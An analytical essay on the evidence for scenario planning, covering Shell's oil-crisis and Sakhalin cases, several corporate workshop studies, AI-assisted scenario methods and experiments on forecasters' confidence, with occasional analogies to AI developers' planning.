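In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to Western countries that supported Israel. The price of crude rose from $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks, according to *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019). Wack wrote that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, and that his own team only then appreciated how powerful scenarios were. He gives no second count of decision centres from before the embargo, so it is unclear how many of the remaining two-thirds the revised scenarios had already persuaded.

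Oil executives everywhere changed their minds that winter, so the scenarios matter only if Shell responded faster or better than it would have without them. Wack argues plausibly that it did. Shell was a loose group of national companies, and because managers from Finland to New Zealand now shared an understanding of the crisis, each could adapt to local conditions without waiting for instructions from London. But Wack doesn't compare Shell's response with any other company's.

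The scenarios were also less accurate than their reputation suggests. The planners had expected the disruption to come in 1975. The highest oil price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel, a little over half of what buyers were soon paying. Jefferson adds that Shell's operating companies underestimated how badly the disruption would affect growth and inflation, while his colleagues on the scenario team wrongly expected oil exporters to have serious trouble investing their surplus income. Still, a manager who had planned for $6.15 was better off than one who had planned for $2.75.

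### Warnings to governments

After the September 1972 presentation, Shell's top management also decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries informally. Wack's team described what a disruption would do to each country's balance of payments and inflation. Wack concluded from these talks that governments would react only after a disruption had happened, and he admitted that his team had not yet learned how to change officials' mental models. This conclusion was one of his reasons for discarding the B family, since B2 assumed that consuming countries would have the foresight to cut their oil use at once.

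In May 1973 the planners produced a 38-page report, known as the "Pink Book", which set out a single crisis scenario and urged governments to give it immediate attention. The report recommended cutting energy waste to save on imports. According to Turnbull, Wack and his colleagues were visiting governments to make this case in October 1973, and the embargo began later that month.

Turnbull argues that Shell's ideas influenced British policy once the crisis had started. Former and seconded oil-company employees brought scenarios, and the related idea of energy conservation, into Edward Heath's government and its in-house think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff. He describes Wack's own role as indirect and notes that other oil companies had also issued warnings. The British case is therefore better evidence that Shell contributed to the policy response than that the response was due to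 Shell. Shell's briefings did not make ministers act early, but they helped supply ideas that officials could use when they had to act.

Shell had a stake in the advice it gave. In Turnbull's view, it wanted to discourage both the nationalisation of oil and government interference in its business, and its version of energy conservation served those aims. When an industry warns officials about a problem that involves its own business, they have to judge the analysis and the lobbying together, which may be one reason they wait. Governments have the same problem when AI developers brief them about AI risks.

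### What Shell did differently

The investment most clearly linked to a Shell scenario is one that Shell later abandoned. In 1971 the planners expected higher oil prices to help coal and nuclear power. Jefferson writes that this led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a high-temperature nuclear reactor, in 1973. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981. Davidson, by then the former head of planning, recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the group's coal and nuclear investments. That is strong testimony, by the standards of this field, that the planners influenced decisions, but the nuclear investment was costly. Jefferson says that some people could already see problems with nuclear construction times and safety in 1971.

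It is harder to show that the scenarios helped Shell. Vecchiato writes that Shell recovered from the crisis faster than its competitors, and points out that by 1972 it had already begun to diversify into distribution and gas, with a major new gas plant in Brunei. But if a gas plant takes roughly the five years Wack gave for a new oil facility, the plant is weak evidence that the scenarios helped, because Shell committed to it in the 1960s, before the planners had presented any of them.

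Cornelius and colleagues credit the scenarios with raising Shell's profit margins to the top of its peer group after the embargo. They add that Shell's market value was 35 per cent below Exxon's in 1970 and 25 per cent above it at the end of 1994. Two of the three authors were economists at Shell when they wrote this. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the scenarios from everything else that happened to both companies in those 24 years. The article also dates the embargo to October 1974, which is a year late.

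Wilkinson and Kupers reach a much more cautious verdict, which carries weight because they worked for Shell, admire its method and might have liked to report otherwise. They interviewed current and former top executives and almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They include the oil crises of the 1970s in this finding and call that part of Shell's reputation mythology. In their view, Shell's global scenarios created business value only indirectly, while narrower ones about a particular project or country did so directly.

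Fosbrook, the historian who traced the method's spread through American companies, goes further and doubts that Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. In Turnbull's summary, Fosbrook argues that the story belongs more to business schools than to business history, and that Wack's reputation owes much to later promotion by a former colleague and a business journalist. Turnbull welcomes most of this but replies that Wack's papers do show an influence on the company. One effect he documents is the leadership's decision to warn governments, a much smaller decision than redirecting Shell's investments.

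### The 1986 price fall

Shell's other famous success concerns a fall in the oil price. The main source is Arie de Geus, a former director of planning at Shell, whose account appears in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*. In 1985, with oil at $28 a barrel and rising, the planners asked top managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16. They asked what governments, competitors and Shell itself would do. Nobody was allowed to argue about whether the price would fall.

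After these discussions, Shell assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price of oil had dropped to $10 a barrel. De Geus says that other companies laid off staff, slowed their investments and tightened central control, while Shell announced two new North Sea oil fields and gave its operating companies more freedom.

The engineers are better evidence than anything in the 1973 story, because Shell moved people to a specific job before the event, when the price gave it little reason to. The two oil fields are weaker evidence, because companies plan such projects for years and the exercise can at most have helped Shell stick to its plans. De Geus is an insider describing his own department's success, and he does not say whether anyone had proposed a cheaper platform before the meeting. Cornelius and colleagues also report that Shell's earlier "Next Wave" scenario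 had included a fall to $18 by 1986 or 1987, so the managers may already have come across the idea.

### Russian gas

Vecchiato's main subject is a later case, Shell's oil and gas project on the Russian island of Sakhalin. An academic from outside Shell, he based his study on company documents, press reports and 26 interviews, many of them with Shell managers. In the early 2000s the planners considered futures in which either oil or gas became the more important fuel, and in which Vladimir Putin's government either welcomed foreign investors or tried to take control. In May 2003 Shell went ahead with pipelines and a plant to export liquefied gas, at an expected cost of $10 billion.

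Most of what followed was not in the scenarios. The Russian government gave the state company Gazprom a monopoly on gas exports and arrested the country's most prominent oil magnate. The project's expected cost doubled, and in 2006 officials suspended its environmental licences. That December, Shell agreed to let Gazprom take control, and Shell's stake fell from 55 to 27.5 per cent. Exports began in 2009. ExxonMobil, which ran a neighbouring project and resisted Gazprom's demands, had not exported gas from it by late 2017.

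Vecchiato concludes that Shell's managers learned from the scenarios that the export plant and the government's ambition to control it mattered most, so they recognised the threat and settled quickly. This is possible, but the scenarios covered both a friendly government and a hostile one, and both oil and gas, so one of them would have resembled whatever happened. Managers also knew from experience in the Middle East and West Africa that governments sometimes take over foreign oil projects. A simpler explanation is that Shell accepted the terms on offer because its licences had been suspended, and industry analysts at the time criticised the company for failing to protect its interests. Vecchiato's case would be more convincing with a record of what the managers expected before they worked with the scenarios. His evidence also stops in 2017, five years before Russia's full-scale invasion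 of Ukraine, so it cannot establish how good an investment Sakhalin turned out to be.

### Why managers listened in some decades and not in others

Shell's managers heard versions of the same warning for more than five years between the first long-term studies and the embargo. The planners failed with the first scenarios, mostly failed with the second, and could try again because they were permanent staff. An outside team running a single workshop would have left after the warm reception in 1972 and never learned that two-thirds of the decision centres had carried on as before. De Geus makes a similar point in his comment on *The Essence of Scenarios*, Wilkinson and Kupers's book about Shell, which he praises for treating scenarios as a sustained practice rather than a one-off exercise.

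Repeating scenario exercises was not enough to make executives use them. In the 1980s Shell still had a scenario team, a famous method and more experience than any rival, yet top management largely ignored its scenarios about global growth and shifts in power. Wilkinson and Kupers report that people have blamed the planners for not listening to executives and for writing about the world at large instead of the energy business. Shell has nearly closed the unit at least three times.

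The difference seems to lie in what managers wanted to know. Around 1970, executives no longer trusted their planning system and knew their main supply agreement would end in the mid-1970s, so they had a use for someone who could tell them what might come next. In the 1985 exercise, executives also faced a question about their own business. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, tried to find such questions by interviewing Shell's leaders at length before writing anything. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each.

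Even with that much preparation, the planners could not always control how quickly their work influenced the company. In the mid-1980s, the chairman of Shell's managing directors told the team to examine what environmental concerns would mean for the energy business. Although he had the authority and good reason to demand this work, it took years to shape opinion across the group. In 1998, Shell published a sustainability report that acknowledged the challenge of climate change.

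## Company cases compared: why some exercises changed strategy

Unlike Shell, many companies have no permanent scenario team. They hire outsiders for a few workshops, and the project ends whether or not anyone acts on the results. Researchers have published detailed accounts of three such exercises, at companies they call Beta Co, ABC Co and Alpha-a. Only ABC Co changed its strategy afterwards. All three exercises began with private interviews based on the same seven questions, so readers can compare what managers thought before seeing any scenarios.

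### Beta Co's managers already knew the danger

Beta Co was a major corporation whose main product was becoming obsolete. Hodgkinson and Wright interviewed the nine members of its senior management team, who all later took part in the workshops. Wright and colleagues reprint many of the answers. One manager said that if the company carried on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". Another thought new technology could kill the main product by 2005, 2010 or 2015.

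The managers also worried about the obvious alternative, moving into new markets. One called the team "a group of talented amateurs" at diversification. Another admitted that the company had no track record in the market it was trying to enter, where customers were already settled with other suppliers.

Some managers contradicted themselves. One called diversification "crucial now" but said the business would probably still be fine in ten years without it. The manager who feared new technology had joined the company partly to help it diversify, but thought diversifying might be unnecessary. Several said the decision belonged to the board of directors. Hodgkinson and Wright interpreted such answers as what Janis and Mann call defensive avoidance.

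In the workshops, the managers concluded that several technological changes were certain and would eventually replace the main product. They then devised alternative strategies, but none worked across the scenarios, so Beta Co was left with its existing strategy. Hodgkinson and Wright called their own attempt "largely unsuccessful". Wright and colleagues think the exercise made matters worse by reviving a worry the managers had learned to live with.

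This verdict assumes that a successful exercise produces a new strategy. If Beta Co had no good alternative, the exercise gave its managers an accurate but unwelcome answer. They could still have used it, for example by selling the business while it was profitable, but there is no sign that they did.

### A whisky bottler that changed its business

ABC Co blended, bottled and stored whisky in Scotland for a privately owned drinks group and for outside brands. Wright and colleagues interviewed six of its senior managers, whose main ambition was to bottle 25 per cent more. The managers knew the company depended on two brands and could not survive losing either, but they sounded more confident than worried.

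The exercise took three workshops. In the first, the managers discussed a summary of their interviews. It mentioned fewer weaknesses than one of them had expected, and another wondered whether that was healthy or complacent. In the second, an outsider challenged their beliefs about how the company created value and who benefited from it. One manager said this had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience". In the third, they built scenarios and worked out how static demand for whisky could give distributors more and more power, until a single distributor dominated Europe.

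By the end of the exercise, the managers saw that the flexibility they had thought of as their main advantage meant ABC Co was carrying its suppliers' and customers' risks. The company was paying for large stocks of empty bottles, labels and caps, and rearranging production whenever customers ordered at short notice.

They proposed to the group's board that ABC Co manage the supply chain for the whole group, using computer systems that let customers track their orders. About 18 months after the exercise, the director of whisky operations told the researchers that the company had taken on this role. This is evidence of a changed decision, though it comes from one executive, and Wright and colleagues say only that the change seemed likely to help the company survive. The outsider may deserve as much credit as the scenarios, since some of the managers' strongest reactions came before they had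 built any scenarios.

### Can interviews predict which exercises will work?

The seven questions cover managers' roles, the issues they most want to know about, how those issues would develop in a good future and in a bad one, landmark events in the company's history, major decisions ahead, and the epitaph they would like. Wright and colleagues selected the answers relevant to Janis and Mann's model and sorted them into categories, and the results for the two companies were very different.

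| What the quotation expressed | Beta Co | ABC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current strategy is a serious risk | 12% | 23% |
| Keeping the current strategy is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
| Changing strategy is a serious risk | 10% | 0% |
| A better strategy is a realistic hope | 0% | 10% |
| A better strategy is not a realistic hope | 16% | 1% |
| Delay, passing on responsibility or talking up the current strategy | 33% | 13% |

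Wright and colleagues claim that consultants can use such interviews to judge a company's receptiveness "with reasonable confidence". If the answers resemble Beta Co's, managers are already avoiding a dilemma and a typical exercise will probably fail. If they resemble ABC Co's, managers have not yet recognised their dilemma or begun to avoid it, so they may be willing to examine it.

If this is right, the companies that best understand the danger they face can be the worst candidates for a scenario exercise. An AI developer whose executives talk openly about catastrophic risks but see no way to slow down while rivals continue would resemble Beta Co more than ABC Co.

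But the evidence for the claim is weak. Wright and colleagues analysed ABC Co's interviews to explain a success they already knew about. A proper test would classify interviews at many companies before running the exercises. Some of their classifications are also doubtful. They counted a manager's remark that the key issue was "getting the efficiency up" as a belief that the current strategy was safe, and their published list includes another manager's remark twice. Managers passed on responsibility in 7 per cent of the quotations from ABC Co and 6 per cent of those from Beta Co. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the companies differed in other ways that could matter, such as leadership and power over their markets.

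### A chief executive who did not move

Alpha-a made electronic units that control specialised engines. In January 2005 its parent company set out to raise more than $34 million, its largest investment in thirty years, to expand production from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000. O'Keefe and Wright describe the prospectus as highly optimistic. It assumed that Alpha-a would win all the work that engine makers outsourced, giving it 87 per cent of the world market. Most of the data came from Alpha-a's biggest customer, whose own forecasts kept changing. At the end of 2004 the customer expected to need 5,000 units a month, but by August 2005 its forecast had dropped as low as 2,700.

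That month, the company started a scenario exercise to decide how far to expand. The team of six directors, including the chief executive, seemed ideal because they had the authority to act on the results and were willing to be interviewed on tape. In October the organisers sent them a 22-page report of anonymous quotations from the interviews. Every director except the chief executive thought the expansion was very risky. The chief executive remained enthusiastic about it, the process stalled, and key members of the team disengaged.

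The question the exercise asked was part of the problem. The board had already decided to expand, so the exercise covered only how much to expand, while the directors disagreed about whether expanding was wise. The interviews usefully exposed this disagreement within two months, but they could not give the other directors any power over the chief executive. Because the exercise stalled at the interview stage, the case is better evidence about power within companies than about the effect of scenarios.

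### Who or what was at fault at Beta Co?

Hodgkinson and Wright mainly blamed the managers' avoidance and the chief executive, who made it worse. O'Keefe and Wright added that she had a strong need for control and that the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

In 2006 the strategy scholar Richard Whittington reinterpreted the case with more attention to the practical work of making strategy, and Hodgkinson and Wright replied that he had misread it. The facilitators can reasonably be criticised for running a standard exercise even though they had the interviews before the workshops began. They could have helped the managers find a promising alternative first, or worked with the chief executive separately. In their defence, they worked out what the interviews meant by studying the failure afterwards. In a later paper, Wright and his colleagues accepted the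 practical lesson, advising facilitators to analyse the interviews before deciding how, or whether, to proceed.

The method worked at ABC Co, so its weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation. Still, scenarios can show that a strategy will fail without suggesting a better one. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviewed 137 articles and concluded that the method's techniques for evaluating strategies are underdeveloped. It also notes Hodgkinson and Wright's suggestion that the exercise was premature for a company in a slow-moving industry that was not used to questioning its beliefs. That explanation is less convincing because ABC Co had a similar history of long quiet periods broken by sudden change.

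ABC Co's managers found an alternative because their group could give them a larger role, while Beta Co's managers would have had to enter markets they did not understand. This is the difference that best fits the two outcomes.

### UPS, and a rejection that may have worked

UPS's purchase of the retail chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001 is a much more famous success, but the evidence that scenarios led to it is thinner. MIT Sloan Management Review credits the decision to "Brave New World", one of four scenarios that senior managers considered, but the article calls the example anecdotal. If that scenario alone persuaded them, they may have treated it as a forecast. We would need to know how they expected the shops to perform in the other three scenarios to tell whether they used the method as intended.

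The same article describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The credit union's managers had considered scenarios in which they could not depend on Enron for growth. They had made the credit union less dependent on Enron, and it survived. Their strategy is closer to a robust option, because relying less on a single sponsor is sensible in most futures. But the case is still a success story chosen after the event, and a manager could have seen the danger without scenarios.

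A case from NASA shows that an exercise can look like a failure and still have an effect. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of the case by Steven González and Loizos Heracleous. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership developed three futures, including one in which the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic.

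However, they kept discussing the integrator idea. The centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist, and staff adopted terms from the scenarios. An evaluator at the 2006 retreat would have judged the exercise a complete failure. But the study relies heavily on an insider with more than thirty years at NASA, and private companies later carried astronauts, which would have pushed the centre towards partnerships even without the exercise.

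### How long scenario projects take

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, a 2025 article by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, reports that companies often wait six months or more for useful results from scenario exercises. Alpha-a's organisers planned for ten to twelve weeks and overran. Both figures cover only producing the scenarios. Acting on them can take much longer, as it did at Shell.

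The best data on how much time scenario projects take come from Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose's *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested* (2019). They surveyed graduates of their own executive course about 128 scenario projects. Of the respondents, 62 reported spending less time than they had expected, 61 reported spending about the same, and only five reported spending more. The researchers conclude that the method takes less time than people think.

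But the survey asked respondents what percentage of their time they had *wanted* to spend on scenario planning while the project was active. A planner who wanted to spend a day a week on scenarios but managed only a morning may have been busy with other work. The researchers also accept that some projects may have taken less time because key people did not engage with them.

Experience seems to shorten scenario projects. Respondents spent less time on them if they had run more before, or if their organisation had done more scenario planning. This suggests that an AI developer could speed up later exercises by keeping the same team together. Respondents at larger organisations also spent less time, while those at companies with more varied businesses spent more. Repeating steps within a single project made no significant difference to the time spent.

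Respondents also tended to give lower quality ratings to projects they spent less time on. The survey does not show whether rushing made those projects worse or whether people lost interest in projects that were already weak. Either way, companies have a reason to be careful about trying to save time.

### What generative AI speeds up

The 2025 article describes a faster method used at two companies, the Finnish food producer Fazer and the British insurer Unum Limited. Planners start from the "ghost scenario", the unstated assumptions about the future behind a company's current strategy. They pick a few of these assumptions and build scenarios that contradict them. Language models help find evidence for and against each assumption and later turn workshop notes into stories and short videos.

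Unum began its scenario exercise in January 2025. Its strategy team took assumptions from a survey of executives and grouped them into 15 topics. In February, staff and outside experts spent a day working out chains of events that could lead to different versions of Britain in 2040. The final scenarios tested two assumptions about whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene. The executive team saw them in March, in time for a draft strategy due to go to the board in May. Fazer's team had about half a dozen scenarios within two months of starting.

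Ramirez and colleagues estimate that generative AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. Much of the remaining time saved probably came from focusing on a few assumptions, which planners could do without AI.

AI developers may have to make decisions quickly, so the speed of an exercise matters to them. The imaginary board in the earlier example had eight weeks before its training run. A six-month project would finish too late to help, and even an exercise as fast as Unum's would leave almost no time to develop an alternative.

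Whether the faster method keeps the benefits depends on which work the software replaces. Wack believed that managers had to rebuild their picture of the world themselves. People still did this work at both companies, and at Fazer 20 senior staff met for two days to do it. Unum's team also read the original sources the language model found, and Fazer asked outside experts to check its scenarios. A company that used a model to choose the assumptions and write the scenarios, then emailed them to its executives, would save more time but lose most of what Wack valued.

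The exercises appear to have changed beliefs. Fazer's team had mainly thought of climate change as a matter of cutting emissions, and came to see it as a threat to the crops the company buys. Unum reported a clearer view of how the main uncertainties might affect its choices. But the article does not describe any investment or plan that either company changed as a result. Two of its four authors work for the companies, and neither company ran a slower exercise for comparison. Independent evidence is scarce. Chermack and colleagues, who edited a 2026 journal issue on scenario planning, report that several papers on AI did not pass review, and call the subject "under-explored".

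### Conditions for changing a strategy

Fazer's planners concluded that managers too easily put scenarios aside unless the scenarios are part of the company's existing strategy process. Balarezo and Nielsen report a similar observation from van der Heijden, the former head of Shell's scenario team, who saw most failures when companies tried to get a strategy from a single stand-alone exercise.

Making scenario exercises part of the planning cycle also has risks. Robert Grant's 2003 study of eight of the world's largest oil companies found that their planning systems helped them coordinate decisions and adapt to change, but produced little innovation. Scenarios can also become paperwork. In a study by Belinda Wade and others that Chermack and colleagues summarise, most of 24 large Australian companies gave little detail in public reports about how climate scenarios had informed their strategy,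 and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. The companies may have done more in private, but a rule requiring AI developers to publish their scenario exercises could easily turn those exercises into paperwork too.

The table lists seven conditions that writers on scenario planning often recommend. Reviews offer some support for these conditions, but Balarezo and Nielsen drew their own list largely from single case studies and often had to infer conditions that the original researchers had not tested.

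| Condition | Supporting case | Counter-case | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority wants new thinking | Shell's executives had lost faith in their planning system by about 1970 | ABC Co's managers mainly wanted to bottle more whisky | Moderate at Shell, weak elsewhere |
| Managers have time to absorb the scenarios | The Johnson Space Center took up an idea its leaders had first rejected | ABC Co needed only three workshops to find a new strategy | Moderate, though other events also had time to influence managers |
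| Those who decide take part | ABC Co's senior team built the scenarios and took a proposal to the group's board | Alpha-a's directors took part, and the process stalled | Weak, because deciders took part in failures too |
| The scenarios fit managers' concerns | Shell's 1985 exercise on a fall in the oil price | Beta Co's exercise addressed its managers' greatest worry | Mixed |
| A workable alternative is available | ABC Co found one and changed, while Beta Co found none and did not | Alpha-a could have chosen a smaller expansion, but its chief executive did not move | The clearest contrast, but from very few companies |
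| The exercise feeds into the planning cycle | Unum's scenarios were ready for its next strategy | Many Australian companies reported climate scenarios with little visible effect | Weak, with no documented change of strategy at Unum |
| The facilitators are skilled | An outsider's challenge unsettled ABC Co's managers | George Wright, an experienced researcher, helped run the exercises at Beta Co and Alpha-a | Weak, because nobody compared facilitators at the same company |

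Alpha-a shows that this table is not a reliable checklist. Its directors had authority and took part themselves, the exercise concerned a decision they were about to make, and they had smaller expansions to choose from. One person's refusal to reconsider was enough to keep the exercise from succeeding, even though the conditions in August 2005 pointed to success.

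## Experiments and statistical studies of scenario planning

We can't know whether ABC Co, the whisky bottler, would have changed without its workshops. Experiments can make this kind of comparison on a smaller scale, for example by giving scenarios to some people and not to others. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment and found only three, all with students. They then ran three studies with working experts who were advising public agencies on real investments.

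These studies test whether scenarios change people's minds, and in which direction. The company cases relied mostly on managers' own accounts for this. However, the studies cannot show whether an institution would act.

### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

A common argument for scenarios is that they reduce overconfidence, because a manager who has considered several futures should be less sure of any one of them. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this with MBA students. They forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share by giving a range that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure.

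Schoemaker had no control group, so some students may have widened their ranges simply because he asked them twice. Later accounts of his questions differ. Phadnis and colleagues describe questions about strategic issues that the students chose themselves, while *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* mentions a question about the number of medals at a coming Olympics. Schoemaker ran two experiments on ranges, so these accounts may describe different ones.

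*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) reports an experiment with 186 psychology undergraduates. They read one scenario, two scenarios or none about how a quantity, such as the world's population or the murder rate in Chicago, might change, and then forecast it over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

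The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "confidence" can mean either how narrow a range people give or how sure they say they are. Suppose an official forecasts that AI systems will do 40 per cent of the research at a leading developer in 2028, with a range of 30 to 50 per cent. After an exercise she widens the range to between 15 and 75 per cent. She may still rate herself as more confident, because she can now explain how each extreme might come about. Schoemaker measured the range, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured the range and the rating separately. They found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were, even though every type raised their confidence ratings.

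Phadnis and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the disagreement. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students probably knew more about the things they were forecasting. The experiments differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Neither experiment shows whether scenarios make people's confidence more accurate. A wider forecast range is an improvement only if the old one would have missed the true figure too often, and nobody can fully check a fifty-year forecast made in 1996 until 2046. Asking participants in an AI exercise how confident they feel, as a feedback form might, is a poor test of whether the exercise has reduced their overconfidence.

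Besides tempting managers to settle on a midpoint, as Wack warned, a pair of opposite scenarios may lead people to exaggerate what each one implies. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made forecasts based on a best-case or worst-case scenario. When they had also seen the opposite scenario, their forecasts were more extreme in the direction of the scenario they were using, and they were more confident in those forecasts.

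### Framing bias and the quality of decisions

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A board may approve a safeguard that "catches 90 per cent of dangerous outputs" but reject an equally good one that "misses 10 per cent". Scenarios might reduce this bias if they lead people to look at a choice from several sides.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested the effects of scenario planning on 252 graduate management students, who were randomly assigned to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did.

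Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than Schoemaker's comparison. Comparing scenarios with other planning tools is also useful, since a company that drops its scenario exercise will probably do some other kind of planning instead. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) used a similarly demanding comparison, in which people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with software that presented either scenarios or forecasts.

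However, the students in Meissner and Wulf's experiment rated the quality of their own decisions, and someone who has just spent hours on an elaborate process has reason to think it led to a good decision. This is less of a problem for the framing result, because an experimenter can detect a bias that students do not notice. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* raises a different objection, that students working on a simplified problem may not react as executives would to a real one.

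### Experts judging real transport investments

The field studies by Phadnis and colleagues avoid many of these weaknesses. They took place in workshops for a project on American freight transport, held at a state department of transportation, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. The hosts wanted advice on what to invest in over the next 30 years. Organisers handpicked the participants for their knowledge. Typical participants were chief executives and owners of transport and consulting firms, transport executives at large companies, and managers at government planning agencies.

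Two to five days before each workshop, the experts said individually what they would recommend for each investment. In the first two studies, they also said how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of experts in each, and sent them a description of that scenario.

Each group spent the morning on its own scenario. The experts watched a video set in that future, discussed what the region would need, and used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments. Each also had to veto between one and three investments that would be wasteful in that scenario. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon the groups compared their verdicts and looked for robust options, ruling out any investment that was wasteful in even one scenario. At the end of the day they answered the questions once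 more.

The agencies wanted advice from all the experts, so all of them took part in the workshop. The studies therefore have no control group and compare the same experts before and after the workshop.

At the state department, which was considering 16 investments, experts judged the investments before the workshop and again after the afternoon session, giving 343 pairs of judgments. In 55.1 per cent of the pairs, the expert had changed the recommendation, the level of confidence in it, or both. The same was true of 69.5 per cent of the 285 pairs at the port, which was considering 15 investments.

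Experts' average confidence hardly changed after they used the scenarios. Those at the state department were "highly certain" of 158 judgments beforehand and 157 afterwards. At the port, average confidence, measured on a finer scale, was 81.1 per cent before and 81.4 per cent after. These results fit neither Schoemaker's finding nor Kuhn and Sniezek's. Phadnis and colleagues concluded that using several scenarios does not generally make experts more or less confident.

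### How judgments can change while the average stays the same

Suppose ten directors are each 80 per cent confident that an AI developer should start its next training run on time. Five of them work through a scenario in which a rival races ahead, and their confidence rises to 90 per cent. The other five work through one in which the rival waits, and their confidence falls to 70 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the exercise had no effect, even though it changed all ten directors' confidence.

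The average can also hide a change in the advice itself. Experts at the state department recommended making the investment in 274 of the 343 judgments (80 per cent) before the workshop and in 249 (73 per cent) afterwards. This suggests that they became somewhat more selective. Phadnis and colleagues do not discuss this shift, though the agency may have cared about it more than about confidence.

But random inconsistency also produces changes that cancel out. People who answer the same question twice, several days apart, often give slightly different answers even if nothing has happened in between. If experts would have changed 40 per cent of their judgments without a workshop, the workshop would account for only about 15 of the 55 percentage points at the state department. Nobody knows the real figure, because the studies had no control group. The port's finer scale also gave its experts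 more ways to change an answer, which may explain part of its higher figure.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios mattered, because inconsistency alone would not shift experts' judgments towards their group's findings. After the morning session at the port, experts had changed 288 of 404 judgments. Overall, 47 per cent of the changed judgments became more favourable to the investment and 53 per cent became less favourable. Where the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent became more favourable. Where the group had found it wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable.

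Even so, more than a third of the changed judgments about useful investments became less favourable. The same experts had classified each investment as useful or wasteful by vote just before they answered the questions again. They may have wanted to be consistent with their votes or been persuaded by colleagues, and the study cannot separate these influences from the effect of the scenario.

These results also show a risk in using only one scenario. In the morning questions, the researchers asked experts what the agency should do over the next 30 years, without telling them to assume that their scenario would come true. The experts still moved towards whatever suited their scenario, even though the researchers had assigned it at random. An AI exercise that plays out a single future could likewise leave participants favouring measures that suit that future, however unlikely it is.

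Experts changed their judgments less often when they were already certain. At the state department, they changed 36 per cent of the judgments they had made with the highest confidence, and about 70 per cent of the rest. The port's figures were similar. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that people may discount a scenario that conflicts with what they firmly believe, or that some scenarios matched the future these experts already expected and so gave them no reason to change. A simpler, statistical reason is that someone at the top of the scale cannot become more confident.

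### A modest move towards flexibility

The study at the federal agency asked experts how to invest, as well as where. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports, 27 experts chose among four strategies. These ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure and deciding later how to spend it, the most flexible.

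| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4, money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is the most useful result of the three studies for anyone planning under uncertainty, because encouraging flexibility is one of the main aims of scenario planning. An AI developer might similarly switch from buying a particular safety tool to reserving the money until it knows what its next model can do.

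There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The experts had read in the questionnaire that the strategies differed in flexibility, and had just spent the afternoon discussing which investments would do well across different futures, so some may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, but the statistical test treated the answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

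Half of the final choices were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the poor state of American infrastructure may have made immediate projects seem necessary in any future, but accept that scenarios may have a limited effect on flexibility. They also note that their experts were not accountable for the recommendations and used the scenarios only once. Nobody checked whether the new preferences lasted or whether the agency spent its money differently.

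### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Scenarios persuade partly because they explain how one event leads to another. The same detail can make a future seem more probable than it is. Consider a story with six steps:

1. An AI developer's model takes over most of the company's experiments.
2. The company keeps this secret.
3. An employee tells a newspaper.
4. A rival drops some safety tests to catch up.
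5. The rival's model causes a serious accident.
6. The government halts all large training runs.

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and the chance that all six happen is about 26 per cent. Adding six more such steps lowers it to about 7 per cent.

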